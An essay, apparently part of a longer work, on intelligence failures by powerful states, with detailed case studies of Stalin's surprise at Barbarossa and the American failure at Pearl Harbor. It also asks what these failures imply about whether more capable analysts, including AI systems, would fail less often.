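# Intelligence failures by well-resourced states as evidence about capable analysts

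## What counts as an intelligence failure, and what past failures could show

Intelligence is information about opponents that government officials gather, check and interpret so that leaders can act on it. Much of the raw material is public, such as newspapers, broadcasts and speeches. The rest comes from secret sources, including agents inside foreign governments, intercepted communications, and photographs from aircraft and satellites. The large powers spend heavily on this work and employ thousands of specialists, yet they have made some of the best-known intelligence mistakes of the past century. The Soviet Union was unprepared for the German invasion in 1941, and the United States was wrongly convinced in 2002 that Iraq was hiding banned weapons.

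An intelligence failure is a seriously wrong or missing judgement about an opponent, or a correct judgement that did not lead to an appropriate response. The term covers more than surprise attacks, in which the victim is unprepared because it did not expect the attack at all, or did not expect its timing, place or method. *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* gives the Iranian revolution of 1979 as an example of a failure without an attack. The revolution brought down the Shah, on whom American strategy in the Persian Gulf depended.

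Scholars have never agreed on one definition of intelligence failure, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine. The most useful distinction comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the Iranian and Iraqi cases for the CIA and afterwards. *Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis 2010) distinguishes a mismatch between an estimate (an intelligence service's formal judgement about what is true or likely) and later knowledge from work that falls short of what one can expect of good intelligence. The first can happen without the second, as when an analyst reads thin evidence carefully and wrongly concludes that a neighbour will not attack. A better reasoner would have caught a mistake in the reasoning, but might well have reached the same wrong conclusion if the evidence itself pointed to it, perhaps with less confidence.

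### One report, from intercept to response

Suppose two hostile states face each other across a river. An officer in the northern state radios a bridging regiment, which lays temporary bridges for tanks, and orders it to reach the river by Friday. A listening post in the southern state records the message.

That recording is an example of collection, which means gathering information rather than interpreting it. Collection could easily have failed here if the northern officer had sent a courier, the southern post had been listening to another frequency, or the tape had waited a week for a translator. Jervis calls intelligence a game between hiders and finders in which the hiders usually have the easier job, because intentions are often known to only a few people and can change quickly. He adds that a gap in collection may result from choices made years earlier. For example, whether the United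 States could have had good sources inside Iraq in 2002 depended partly on how hard it tried to recruit them in the 1990s.

Someone must then check that the source is genuine. This is usually quick for an intercept, although the north may have sent the order intending the south to overhear it. An agent's report needs more care. The informant may have heard the story from a friend, and the case officer who handles the informant may have translated it loosely. Anyone in the chain can also embellish the report or invent something for money.

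Analysis comes next. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst, says that "a secret is just data until someone explains what it means" (Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*). The regiment could be preparing an invasion, joining an exercise or replacing a bridge that a flood washed away. Analysts compare the intercept with everything else they have, and their expertise can mislead as well as help them. During the Second World War, Britain's main rocket expert looked at the object on German test stands and declared that it could not be a rocket. He knew only solid-fuel rockets, and a solid-fuel rocket of that size was impracticable. The object was the V-2, which had a liquid-fuel engine, and Britain had no expert on those.

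A less obvious error is counting the same evidence twice. If a satellite photograph shows trucks at the river and an agent reports "activity" there, the two seem to confirm each other, but the agent may only have seen the same trucks. Analysts also tend to scrutinize reports less when they fit what the analysts already believe.

Suppose that the southern analysts correctly conclude that an invasion is likely. Their conclusion becomes a warning only when it reaches someone able to act on it. They must also choose when to speak. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a study that returns to Pearl Harbor, treats this as a decision in its own right, between alerting the leader now on partial evidence and waiting until the situation is clearer. Waiting gives the analysts more information but leaves less time to prepare.

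Readers of intelligence also have little time. Joseph Nye had chaired the body that writes America's joint intelligence estimates and had served as an assistant secretary of defense. He told a government commission that on his mornings at the Pentagon he had about five minutes, and sometimes less, to read a two-page summary (Nye 1996, *Testimony of Joseph Nye*). A reader with so little time is unlikely to see a careful qualification on page twelve.

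Next the southern president has to decide. She may disbelieve the warning, or believe it and still refuse to mobilize because mobilization is expensive or might provoke the attack she fears. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) traces major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and much less to analysts who overlook data. Betts held that view for decades. *Enemies of Intelligence* (Dujmovic, 2007), a review of Betts's later book of the same name, quotes him: "Failures occur more often at the consuming than the producing end of intelligence." Betts also denied that analysis and decision follow a tidy order. The questions a president asks shape what analysts look for next.

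Even a good decision can fail in the response. The order may reach the garrison after the shelling has begun, or the south may reinforce the main crossing while the north lays its bridges ten kilometres downstream.

Better analysts cannot prevent every intelligence failure, because the other stages can still fail. Suppose each of the five stages (collection, analysis, warning, decision and response) works 90% of the time, independently of the others. The whole sequence then succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Perfect analysis alone raises that to 0.9⁴, or about 66%. These figures are made up, and real stages are not independent. A good analyst can ask for better collection, and a leader listens more closely to an analyst who has been right before.

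### The basic terms

A *miss* is a failure to warn of an attack that comes. For example, the southern analysts take the bridging regiment for part of an exercise, and the tanks cross on Saturday. A *false alarm* is a warning of an attack that does not come, as when the south calls up its reservists and the regiment repairs a bridge and goes home. Unless a service gets better evidence or becomes more skilled, it can reduce its misses only by accepting more false alarms, which cost money and make the next warning harder to believe.

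*Signals* are pieces of information that point to the event that actually happens, and *noise* is the irrelevant or misleading information around them. For example, one night's messages might include an order to a regiment and forty others about boots, leave and diesel. If an invasion follows, the order was a signal and the other messages were noise, but if the regiment only repairs a bridge, the order was noise too. Because the labels depend on the outcome, no analyst could have sorted the messages with certainty that night.

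*Deception* is an opponent's deliberate hiding of true signs and planting of false ones, as when the north moves its tanks at night and runs a dummy radio network far from the river. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies fed German commanders many apparently separate reports that agreed on the wrong beaches. Even when nobody is practising deception, knowing that it is possible lowers the value of accurate information, as Jervis observes, because any report might be a plant.

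*Politicization* means bending analysis toward what its users want to hear, whether under orders or in anticipation of their wishes. A southern analyst who knows that the minister has staked his career on friendship with the north changes "likely" to "possible" before anyone asks. Curlee describes a real and more direct case from Baghdad in March 2005, when a general sat down at her laptop, deleted a graph of rising attacks from a briefing for the president, and told her to print the rest, which she did. She also describes subtler methods, such as asking repeated questions that make the desired answer plain, using reports selectively, and punishing analysts who reach unwelcome conclusions.

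Writers disagree about how common politicization is. Zulauf, in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, drew on surveys by the American intelligence community's ombudsman and judged it rare, even under a definition that includes analysts who slant their own work. Curlee, writing after a wave of dismissals in 2025, describes a system in which fear had become widespread. Surveys are probably better at detecting orders to slant analysis than at detecting analysts who anticipate what their superiors want, because, as Curlee notes, people who bend under indirect pressure can tell themselves that they were merely persuaded.

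Politicization also differs from ordinary bias. Tomes (2015), in *On the Politicization of Intelligence*, points out that biases such as mirror imaging, the assumption that foreigners think the way one's own side does, are largely unconscious and can occur even when no policymaker wants a particular conclusion.

### Secrets and mysteries

Intelligence officers distinguish *secrets*, which are facts about an opponent that somebody is hiding, from *mysteries*, which are questions that have no answer yet. Nye's example of a secret was the size of the warhead on a Soviet SS-20 missile, which a spy could learn. His example of a mystery was whether Boris Yeltsin would still be president of Russia in a year. A spy could not have learned that even from Yeltsin's papers, because Yeltsin did not know either.

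In the invented case, the north's crossing plan is a secret. If the northern president has not decided whether to give the order on Friday, what he will do is a mystery, and even an agent close to him could report only that he was hesitating. Once he decides, his decision is a secret, and there may be a few hours left to discover it.

Puzzles and mysteries call for different work. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Risks and Riddles*, Gregory Treverton defines a puzzle as a question that has an answer. He argues that an analyst can only frame a mystery, by identifying the factors that matter and considering how they have interacted before. Much of the material for framing a mystery is public. Nye compared intelligence services to people doing a jigsaw with several good stolen pieces but without seeing the picture on the box, which often had to come from open sources.

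A more capable analyst can therefore use more sources and sharper inference to uncover a secret. If a matter is still undecided, the analyst can better estimate how likely each outcome is but cannot be certain which will happen. The best possible answer may be "The president has not decided, and the chance of an attack this week is about one in three", and a leader who wanted a yes or a no may later call it a failure.

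### The inference from past failures

Well-resourced states failed badly despite having skilled analysts and good sources. A simple argument from this history is that skill and resources are not enough to prevent failure, and that more capable analysts would fail too.

Several scholars hold something close to this view. Betts thinks such failures are inevitable, and Jervis takes their recurrence as a sign that they will continue, even if better work could have prevented particular ones. Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, extends the argument to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2025), he concludes that AI will improve short-term political forecasting but will not eliminate strategic surprise. He gives his reasons in a shorter essay, *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026): the needed data are often missing or corrupt, AI cannot open the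 closed minds of commanders and presidents, and the future is not yet determined.

On a weak reading, the conclusion is that more capable analysts would sometimes fail. This is hard to deny, since no analyst can discover a decision that has not been made. The strong reading, that they would fail about as often or as badly as past analysts did, is a much bolder claim. It does not follow from the premises, because greater skill may prevent many failures even if it cannot prevent all of them.

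A state can spend heavily on intelligence and still reason poorly. A large budget mostly buys collection, and Nye put the analytical share of American intelligence spending at less than 10%. Jervis found that intelligence analysts (and their critics) often failed to frame hypotheses that evidence could refute, left crucial assumptions unexamined, and did not ask what they should expect to see if they were right. If so, the record shows how rich states perform with middling methods, and it is weak evidence about states with excellent ones. But Jervis also thought that better analysis of Iran and Iraq would have made the judgements less certain without reversing them.

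Another difficulty is that writers choose cases because they went wrong. Jervis concedes that a study of failures alone cannot test a causal claim. Even if leaders ignored a dissenting analyst before every disaster, they may also have ignored one before every success, so testing whether this contributed to the disasters requires comparing the two. Successes are hard to find because, as Grabo writes in *Warning Intelligence*, "A non-event attracts no attention." One good example is enough to show that skilled services can fail, but cases chosen for failure cannot support a reliable estimate of how often they do.

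Finally, some of the causes may be peculiar to people and bureaucracies. Betts sorted the obstacles into "outside enemies" (the adversaries themselves), "innocent enemies" (such as negligence and missing skills), and "inherent enemies", which persist whoever does the work. According to Dujmovic, the inherent group includes the limits of human memory and imagination, as well as trade-offs such as speed against accuracy and sharing information against protecting it. Betts could group these together because his purpose was to temper hopes of reform. They need to be separated for an AI analyst, meaning a system that produces judgements for others to use. Such a system might remember every report it had read, but it would still have to choose between warning early and waiting for stronger evidence.

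Six cases offer a test. Four are surprise attacks: Germany's on the Soviet Union and Japan's on Pearl Harbor in 1941, Egypt and Syria's on Israel in 1973, and Hamas's on Israel in 2023. The fifth is a false positive from 2002, when American intelligence confidently concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction that it did not have. The sixth is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. American and British intelligence publicly and correctly warned of it for weeks, while others, including the French and German governments, doubted that it would happen. The cases span more than eighty years, several political systems and very different ways of collecting intelligence, so a cause that recurs across them is unlikely to be specific to one country or one generation of analysts.

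## Germany's attack on the Soviet Union, June 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union before dawn on 22 June 1941 in Operation Barbarossa. About three million men attacked on a front of nearly 2,000 miles. Mallinson (2021), in *Why did Hitler's imperial dreams take Stalin by surprise?*, calls the surprise complete. The two countries had signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939 and divided eastern Europe between them.

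The Soviet leader Joseph Stalin had received warnings for months. Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception, listed 84 of them in *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973). Steury's (2006) review of *What Stalin Knew*, by the retired CIA officer David Murphy, cites a count of 87.

### What Moscow had, and when

The first important report reached Moscow on 29 December 1940, eleven days after Hitler signed the Barbarossa plan. The Soviet military attaché in Berlin reported that Hitler had ordered preparations for war with the Soviet Union and that the war would begin in March. The Russian historian Mikhail Meltyukhov, in *Stalin's Lost Chance*, calls this a major success but points out that much of the report was wrong. The attaché's source had not seen the plan. In a second message, on 4 January, the source added that the Germans hoped to defeat Britain in the spring and so be free to act in the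 east. Anyone who believed the report in full would have expected Britain to fall before Germany attacked the Soviet Union. The real plan set 15 May as the approximate date for completing preparations, and it required Germany to defeat the Soviet Union even before the war with Britain ended.

More precise reports came in the spring. According to Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?*, an agent in Prague reported on 17 April, citing a German officer, that the attack would come in the second half of June. Gorodetsky's *Stalin und Hitlers Angriff auf die Sowjetunion* (1989) relates that in mid-May Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo with sources in the German embassy, learned from a German officer that the date was 20 June. On 16 June the Berlin station reported that Hitler had made his final decision and would attack on 22 June. Pavel Fitin, who ran foreign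 intelligence for the state security service, recalls in a memoir excerpted in Espionage History Archive's *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015) that he did not doubt this report, and that Stalin summoned him the next day. Fitin wrote this after the invasion, so hindsight may have made him remember being more certain than he was.

The Soviets obtained some of their evidence without spies. German aircraft were photographing Soviet airfields and railways, and on 15 April a Soviet fighter forced one down near Rovno, in western Ukraine. The crew blew up the plane, but the Soviets still recovered exposed film and torn maps. Six days later Moscow handed the German embassy a list of 80 border violations from the previous few weeks. In *The First Days of the War*, a study based on the archives of Russia's security service, Vasily Khristoforov reports 185 German aircraft crossing the border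 between October 1940 and 10 June 1941, nearly half of them after the end of April.

The German army across the border was growing too. According to figures Gorodetsky cites, Germany had 34 divisions in the east on 12 March, 59 on 23 April, 100 on 5 June and 124 on the day of the attack. A German infantry division had about 17,000 men. Soviet intelligence followed the build-up but habitually overestimated German strength. At the end of 1938 it estimated that Germany had 7,300 tanks, but eight months later Germany actually had 3,474. These overestimates may have made the later build-up less striking, because a real increase is harder to see when earlier counts are already too high.

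Foreign governments also warned Stalin. A message from Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, reached him on 21 April. It drew on decrypted German signals, but Churchill attributed the information to "a trusted agent", according to the text reproduced on the military history blog Weapons and Warfare. This protected the source and left Stalin unable to judge it. The American diplomat Sumner Welles had told the Soviet ambassador in Washington that Germany would attack by the spring, according to Global Village Space.

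The list of warnings looks overwhelming, partly because historians compiled it afterwards. Meltyukhov argues that the editors of published Soviet documents tended to choose reports that later events confirmed, while less accurate ones remained unknown. This argument does not depend on his much-disputed thesis, which Gorodetsky rejects, that Stalin was planning his own offensive. Steury makes a similar criticism of Murphy, for example that German troop movements in July 1940 were not necessarily connected with an attack. The warnings also conflicted. Kirill Anderson, interviewed in *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, says that they all gave different days for the invasion.

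### The German deception

Germany could not hide a hundred divisions, so it gave innocent reasons for their presence. Murphy found two secret letters in Russian publications in which Hitler told Stalin that the troops had moved east to escape British bombing and to conceal preparations for invading Britain, and gave his word of honour that he would not attack. The letters may not be genuine, though Steury finds them difficult to dismiss.

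In February 1941 the German high command added Operations Shark and Harpoon, which simulated preparations for invading Britain from France and Norway. Ziemke, in *Stalin Deceived*, describes varied disinformation that could lead observers to several wrong conclusions, all somewhat reassuring to Moscow. Most of the bombers and fighters meant for Barbarossa stayed in the west until the last days, which made the supposed invasion of Britain more believable.

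Germany's preparations to invade Yugoslavia and Greece provided another cover for the buildup in March and early April, since some of the troops in the region really were going there. This explanation became much less plausible when the campaign ended and divisions kept arriving on the Soviet border.

By then there was a more plausible alternative explanation for the German buildup. Hitler might be massing troops to frighten Stalin into concessions, and would present an ultimatum before attacking. A serious threat requires much the same visible preparations as an attack, so each new division and overflight fit both explanations and could not show which was right. The ultimatum theory also implied that Stalin had time, since he could wait for German demands and then choose whether to negotiate or mobilize. Germany attacked without making any demands.

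Warnings also lost credibility as predicted attack dates in March and then mid-May passed without an invasion, each failure making the next prediction easier to dismiss. German deception was only partly responsible. Hitler postponed the attack twice, as Churchill records in *The Soviet Nemesis*, a chapter of his war memoirs, so an honest agent could report the planned date correctly and still be wrong.

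### Was Stalin confused, or certain?

Whaley used Barbarossa to dispute the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's idea, developed from Pearl Harbor, that victims of surprise lose the true signals in the noise. He thought German deception had reduced Stalin's uncertainty by giving him a clear but false account of what was happening. On this theory, the best deception makes its victim confident and wrong, and confusing him is second best. American military doctrine now recognizes both kinds. According to a passage reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, deception that adds ambiguity works best on indecisive commanders, who delay. Deception that removes ambiguity exploits what a strong-minded commander already believes and makes him "especially certain and very wrong".

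Stalin mostly fitted new reports into his existing view, as a leader who is certain will, instead of hedging and asking for more information, as a confused one should. On 14 June the Soviet news agency TASS published a statement, reprinted in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *None so Deaf as Will Not Hear*, that rumours of a German attack lacked any substance. A week later his ambassador in Berlin, Vladimir Dekanozov, finally reported that invasion was imminent. According to Weapons and Warfare, Stalin evidently decided that someone had fed Dekanozov disinformation. Steury writes that once Stalin believed in a conspiracy to deceive him, he took any sign of an ulterior motive in a warning as further proof of it.

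But Stalin did hedge somewhat. In mid-May he ordered strong forces to move from the east of the country, and in June more troops moved towards the frontier. Gorodetsky interprets this as a late attempt to forestall a German attack without provoking one. Stalin was therefore probably certain of less than Whaley's theory suggests. He took the danger of war seriously, and he was mainly confident that it would not come without notice or before Hitler had dealt with Britain.

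It is also unclear how much of that confidence the Germans created. In the 2007 introduction to *Stratagem* (Whaley, 1969), his broader study of military deception, Whaley explains that he looked closely for deception wherever a source reported surprise, then sought confirmation from independent sources. Confirming that deception took place does not show that it caused the surprise. Whaley's advice to deceivers includes reinforcing what the enemy already expects, according to the summary in Isegoria's *Some clues will not reach the enemy decision-maker* (2026). Stalin already expected Hitler to avoid a war on two fronts, and might have explained away many of the warnings without German help.

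### Golikov's reports and the danger of disagreeing

On 20 March 1941, Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, sent Stalin a summary of the evidence that described several possible German plans of attack. Military Review's *1941. Where was the 16th Army preparing to redeploy?*, an amateur history, notes that only one was correct. In that plan, three army groups would advance towards Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev, much as they did in June. But Golikov concluded that war was most likely to start after Germany had defeated Britain or made peace with it. He advised treating talk of an inevitable war that spring as disinformation from British, or perhaps even German, intelligence.

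In effect, he graded reports by their conclusions. A warning of an imminent German attack was suspect regardless of who supplied it or how they knew, so fifty such warnings carried no more weight than one. According to HistoryNet's review of Murphy's book, Stalin never saw some of the intelligence, and officials altered other reports to suit his views, especially after Golikov took over.

However, Golikov did not simply suppress bad news. Gorodetsky credits him with stressing to Stalin the importance of the information he forwarded on 20 March and 5 May. On 3 June his directorate asked the state security service to help locate the headquarters of German armies facing the Soviet Union, in a letter quoted in Military Review's *1941. Intelligence about the headquarters of the German armies and tank groups*. Meltyukhov defends even the March conclusion as an honest attempt to interpret contradictory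 material, some of which pointed to talks between Germany and Britain.

Golikov had reasons to be careful. His predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, had insisted on telling Stalin the truth and lost the post in July 1940. A firing squad shot Proskurov in October 1941, while Golikov prospered. Stalin had already executed many of his best foreign intelligence officers, and those who remained knew that disagreeing with him could be dangerous. Haslam (2000), in *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941*, notes that the service had no contact with its agents in London throughout 1940.

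Subordinates who feared Stalin could protect themselves by reporting facts accurately but interpreting them in line with his views. On 2 June Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, gave Stalin a detailed description of German deployments, then concluded that if Germany wanted war with the Soviet Union, it would probably come after an agreement with Britain. Truman Anderson (2000), reviewing Gorodetsky's later book *Grand Delusion*, notes the same combination of accurate facts and reassuring predictions in reports from several of Stalin's best-informed sources. Fear also made their agreement worthless as evidence. A leader learns nothing from subordinates who would endorse his view whatever they had seen, but he may still feel that his experts have confirmed it.

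### The case for Stalin's judgement

Stalin had good reasons to doubt that Germany would attack in June. Germany was still at war with Britain, and he told his entourage that Hitler would not fight on two fronts and could not settle with the British before the middle or end of 1942. He was right that invading the Soviet Union would be a mistake. A year into the campaign, Hitler told the Finnish commander, Carl Gustav Mannerheim, that he would have called anyone crazy who said the Soviets had 35,000 tanks, though he added that he would have invaded anyway. Stalin understood Germany's interests better than Hitler did, but he wrongly expected Hitler to see them the same way.

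Stalin's suspicion of Britain was also reasonable. The British had an obvious interest in drawing him into the war, and some of them were trying to manipulate him. In April the ambassador in Moscow, Stafford Cripps, gave the Soviet government a memorandum that London had not authorized, hinting that Britain might be tempted to make a peace that left Germany free to expand eastward. In May Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, flew to Britain on a peace mission of his own. The British government kept quiet about it, and the Soviet ambassador in London, Ivan Maisky, concluded that some ministers were interested. The Foreign Office then used covert channels to spread a story that Hess's flight showed a growing split over Hitler's policy of collaboration with Moscow. Churchill's warning was true, but his government was also practising deception.

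Finally, visible mobilization might have provoked the attack Stalin feared. His army was not ready, and he had just watched Germany crush Yugoslavia after its government moved closer to Moscow. Gorodetsky thinks a safe policy is hard to find even with hindsight. Anderson replies that Stalin had more options, since he had caused some of his difficulties with Britain himself.

These arguments support a low estimate of the chance of attack in June, but they do not justify leaving aircraft exposed on the ground. Dispersing and camouflaging planes took little effort and would hardly have provoked anyone, so it made sense even if an attack was unlikely. According to Khristoforov, the Soviet air forces lost 1,200 aircraft on the first day, 900 of them on airfields. In the Baltic military district, an order to take off on combat missions arrived at about three in the morning, but the district commander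 cancelled it half an hour later because he suspected a German provocation. That account comes from the criminal file on the district's air commander, who had a strong motive to blame someone else, but it fits the policy Stalin had imposed for months.

### The same mistake in London

British officials misread the build-up as well. Gorodetsky shows that into the first week of June they interpreted it as pressure on Moscow in negotiations they assumed were coming. War History Online's *A Terrible Mistake* explains that the build-up was hard to interpret because decrypts showed German troops moving east, but there was no diplomatic hint of a quarrel. The Foreign Office also had a preconception, dating from 1939, that Hitler and Stalin would end up as firm allies.

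Capable people in London also thought that bargaining was the more likely explanation for the German troop movements. They did not risk execution for contradicting Stalin, so fear cannot have been necessary for the mistake. The British and Soviet errors may not have been fully independent, though. Ivan Maisky, the Soviet ambassador in London, knew the British view well, and Moscow could have taken it as support for its own.

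The British changed their minds before the Soviets did. On 15 June, by Gorodetsky's dating, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, gave Maisky detailed information about German troop concentrations. On 21 June Maisky wrote to Moscow that he still considered an attack unlikely. Fear may have mattered most at this point, by sustaining a mistaken belief after the evidence had turned against it. But the British also had the decrypts, and they risked little by revising their opinion because the German army was not on their border. We cannot separate the effects of these causes by comparing the two countries.

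### The analysts and the leader

Steury concludes that Stalin's intelligence departments served him well and that he alone was responsible for ignoring them. This is fair to the agents who gathered the information but too generous to the officials who interpreted it. Meltyukhov counts at least five Soviet bodies doing intelligence work, and he blames weak analysis in Moscow for letting so much German disinformation through. Stalin received much of the raw material himself and acted as his own chief analyst, and almost nobody around him dared to challenge his theory.

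A better analyst could have asked what would distinguish a bluff from an invasion, and could have given an attack in June a serious probability without waiting for proof. That might have improved the reports, but it would have changed the outcome only if Stalin had been willing to act on them. Betts had this difficulty in mind when he attributed most failures to the users of intelligence. Fitin's service had the correct date six days in advance and reported it to the highest level at once, but Soviet planes were still on their airfields when the German bombers arrived.

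## Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, December 1941

At 7:55 a.m. on Sunday, 7 December 1941, more than 300 Japanese planes from six aircraft carriers attacked the American Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. In less than two hours they destroyed or badly damaged eight battleships and 188 aircraft and caused 3,435 casualties. Japan lost 29 planes and fewer than 100 people. These figures come from Congress's Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946).

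The outbreak of war surprised few senior Americans. They expected Japan to attack within days, but thousands of miles west of Hawaii. Six months earlier, Stalin had not expected Germany to attack, even though he had received the correct date.

### What the United States could read

MAGIC was the American name for decrypted Japanese diplomatic messages. The most valuable were encrypted with a machine the Americans called Purple, which Army codebreakers solved in 1940. The Navy then translated messages on odd days of the month and the Army on even days. MAGIC gave Washington a close view of Japan's negotiating position and growing hostility. It contained no naval or military plans, according to *Pearl Harbor Revisited* (Parker, 2013), a National Security Agency history.

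The Japanese navy sent those plans in its own codes, chiefly one that the Americans called JN-25. A clerk replaced each word with a five-digit number from a book of about 30,000, then disguised that number by adding another from a second book. Codebreakers had to strip off the added numbers before they could start working out what the originals meant. By late 1940 the Americans had made enough progress on the first version that, in Parker's view, only a shortage of staff seemed to keep them from reading it. The US Navy could spare no more than five of its 36 codebreakers in Washington for the work. Japan replaced the code on 1 December 1940, and a year later the Americans still could not read most of the new version.

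American stations kept intercepting the traffic anyway, and recorded 26,581 naval messages in JN-25 and several smaller systems between early September and 4 December 1941. The Navy translated the important ones in 1945 and 1946. Until then its analysts had to work without the text, using details such as call signs, addresses and the direction of the transmitter. This method, known as traffic analysis, gave them a detailed and accurate picture of the forces gathering for an advance into Southeast Asia.

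### The signs, from September to the last hour

On 24 September the Japanese foreign ministry told its consul in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. An American station intercepted the message but sent it to Washington by sea, and codebreakers did not read it until mid-October, according to the History channel's *Japanese gather preliminary data on Pearl Harbor*. Intelligence officers in Washington saw no great significance in it and did not pass it to Hawaii. A follow-up message, which the Americans translated on 3 December, asked for reports at least twice a week.

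There were reasons to read the grid as something other than a bombing plan, though it looks like one in hindsight. Japanese officials were also asking about naval installations at Seattle, San Diego, Panama and Manila, and the head of naval intelligence, Admiral Theodore Wilkinson, testified that the Japanese were known for collecting every scrap of information. A grid also makes reports shorter, and Japan had an obvious interest in knowing when the fleet was ready to sail. The Central Intelligence Group's *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a study of the congressional findings by the CIA's predecessor, notes that even the congressional committee would not call the messages a bomb plot. Japanese officers questioned by Americans after the war did not list the grid among the information the attacking force had used.

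On 27 November, with the negotiations close to collapse, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, sent his Pacific commanders a dispatch that he called a war warning. They included Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet at Pearl Harbor. The dispatch named the Philippines and places in Southeast Asia as likely targets, but not Hawaii, so Kimmel could reasonably read it as a warning that war would begin elsewhere. The Army sent a separate warning to General Walter Short, whose troops were supposed to protect the fleet in harbour. Short thought sabotage was the main local danger. American Heritage's *Pearl Harbor* (2025) describes his planes lined up wing to wing on 7 December, which made them easier to guard against saboteurs but left them more exposed to Japanese bombs.

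Meanwhile the Americans had lost track of Japan's carriers. Japanese warships changed their call signs on 1 December, a month after the previous change, although they normally kept them for six months. The next day Kimmel's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, told him there was no reliable information on four carriers. Kimmel accepted an estimate that they were probably in home waters. There was some support for this, because the Navy's listening unit in the Philippines, which Washington considered the more reliable one, had just reported the carriers of the main fleets still near their Japanese bases. Ships in port have little need for long-range radio, so the carriers' silence did not seem strange. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* nevertheless finds that the silence carried considerable information and that the Americans misread it.

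From 3 December Kimmel also received several reports that Japanese embassies and consulates were destroying their codes. Nearly every witness later agreed that this meant war was close. The reports did not show where it would begin, since Japan had sent orders to destroy codes to London, Hong Kong, Singapore and Manila as well as Washington.

The final diplomatic message arrived in fourteen parts on 6 and 7 December. American codebreakers had the first thirteen by the evening of the 6th, but subordinates did not get them to Stark or General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, that night. The last part followed in the morning, with an instruction to deliver the whole message at 1 p.m. Washington time, which was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii. It was also the middle of the night in the Philippines, and Japanese troops were landing in Malaya at about that time, so even someone who correctly guessed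 that the hour marked an attack would not have known from the hour alone that Hawaii was a target.

Marshall did make that guess, and wrote a warning to all the Pacific outposts. Stark hesitated to add to it because he thought the outposts were already alert and did not want to confuse them. The Army's radio could not get through to Honolulu that morning, so the officer in charge of sending the message used a commercial telegraph company, without telling Marshall about the difficulty. Short received the warning after the raid.

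The last two signs came from Hawaii. At about 6:40 that morning the destroyer Ward and a patrol plane sank a small submarine just outside the harbour. The Ward's report reached the naval base watch officer at 7:12, according to the official findings reprinted in Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*. It then went to Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval district. Navy Secretary Frank Knox wrote in his *Report by the Secretary of the Navy to the President* that Bloch discounted it because there had been false submarine contacts before. Even if the contact was real, a lone submarine might have been scouting.

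At 7:02 two Army privates at a radar station in northern Oahu picked up a large group of aircraft more than 130 miles away. One of them, Joseph Lockard, reported it to the information centre. American B-17 bombers were due from San Francisco that morning, and the officer on duty told him to forget about it (DocsTeach, *Radar Plot from Station Opana, Pearl Harbor, Hawaii*). The radar contact came fifty minutes before the attack, which was too little time to get the battleships out to sea but enough to man the guns and get some fighters into the air. Connecting the planes with the submarine would have helped, but the Navy had the submarine report and the Army had the radar report.

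### Imagining an attack and expecting one

American officers had already considered such an attack. On 18 February 1941 Kimmel wrote to Stark that a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor by submarines, aircraft or both was a possibility. In March the two air commanders in Hawaii, General Frederick Martin and Admiral Patrick Bellinger, wrote in a joint estimate that a fast Japanese raiding force might reach the islands, and planes might attack the fleet, without any warning from intelligence.

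To imagine an attack, a planner only has to show that the enemy could carry it out. To expect one, he has to think it likely enough, during a particular week, to be worth the cost of preparing for it. Long-range patrols wore out aircraft and crews that Kimmel also needed for training and for war. The March estimate described the danger well, but it gave no one a reason to search harder on 7 December than on any other Sunday. (How often such attacks happen in general, the base rate, would have offered little encouragement either.)

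Each commander also relied on the other's service to guard against an attack. Short assumed that the Navy was flying distant patrols, and Kimmel assumed that the Army would have its radar, anti-aircraft guns and fighters on alert. Japanese radio operators had been tracking the American patrol planes by their transmissions for several days and knew that the planes flew only to the southwest, while the carriers approached from the north.

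Beliefs about Japan made the attack seem less likely. American planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*. Stalin had made the same kind of mistake about Hitler. In *Pearl Harbor*, an article written for the CIA, Northridge also blames a faulty stereotype of the Japanese.

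### Washington and Hawaii

MAGIC went only to the president, the secretaries of state, war and the navy, the service chiefs and a few senior officers. The restriction made sense because Japan would have changed its ciphers if it had learned that the Americans were reading them. But it left the commanders most exposed to attack without most of the diplomatic evidence. The Navy had a Purple machine in the Philippines and had intended to send another to Hawaii, but that machine went to the British.

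The officers who ran this system were wrong about who received its intercepts. Stark and his chief of war plans, Admiral Richmond Turner, both thought that Kimmel was receiving MAGIC, but the Navy sent him only occasional paraphrases. Neither of them checked in more than six months. The Army sent Short none of the intercepts because it did not trust its own codes, and its intelligence chief thought the Navy would keep Short informed. Nobody kept a record of who had seen which message.

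Information also moved slowly from Hawaii to Washington. Officers in Hawaii radioed a few of their traffic summaries and mailed the rest, which took about two weeks. So the officers in Washington who knew about the harbour grid had mostly old news of the Japanese fleet. Those in Hawaii who knew that four carriers were missing had never heard of the grid.

Even on the same island, commanders did not always pass on important information. Kimmel did not tell Short about the code burning, which he had not thought vital. Short later said that this news would have affected him more than anything else and that he would have ordered a more serious alert, although there is evidence that his own staff had learned of it from other sources. Bellinger, who was in charge of the Navy's patrol planes, did not know about the war warning. After the raid, the Army had a radar plot of the Japanese planes flying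 back north, but Kimmel said he did not receive it for two days.

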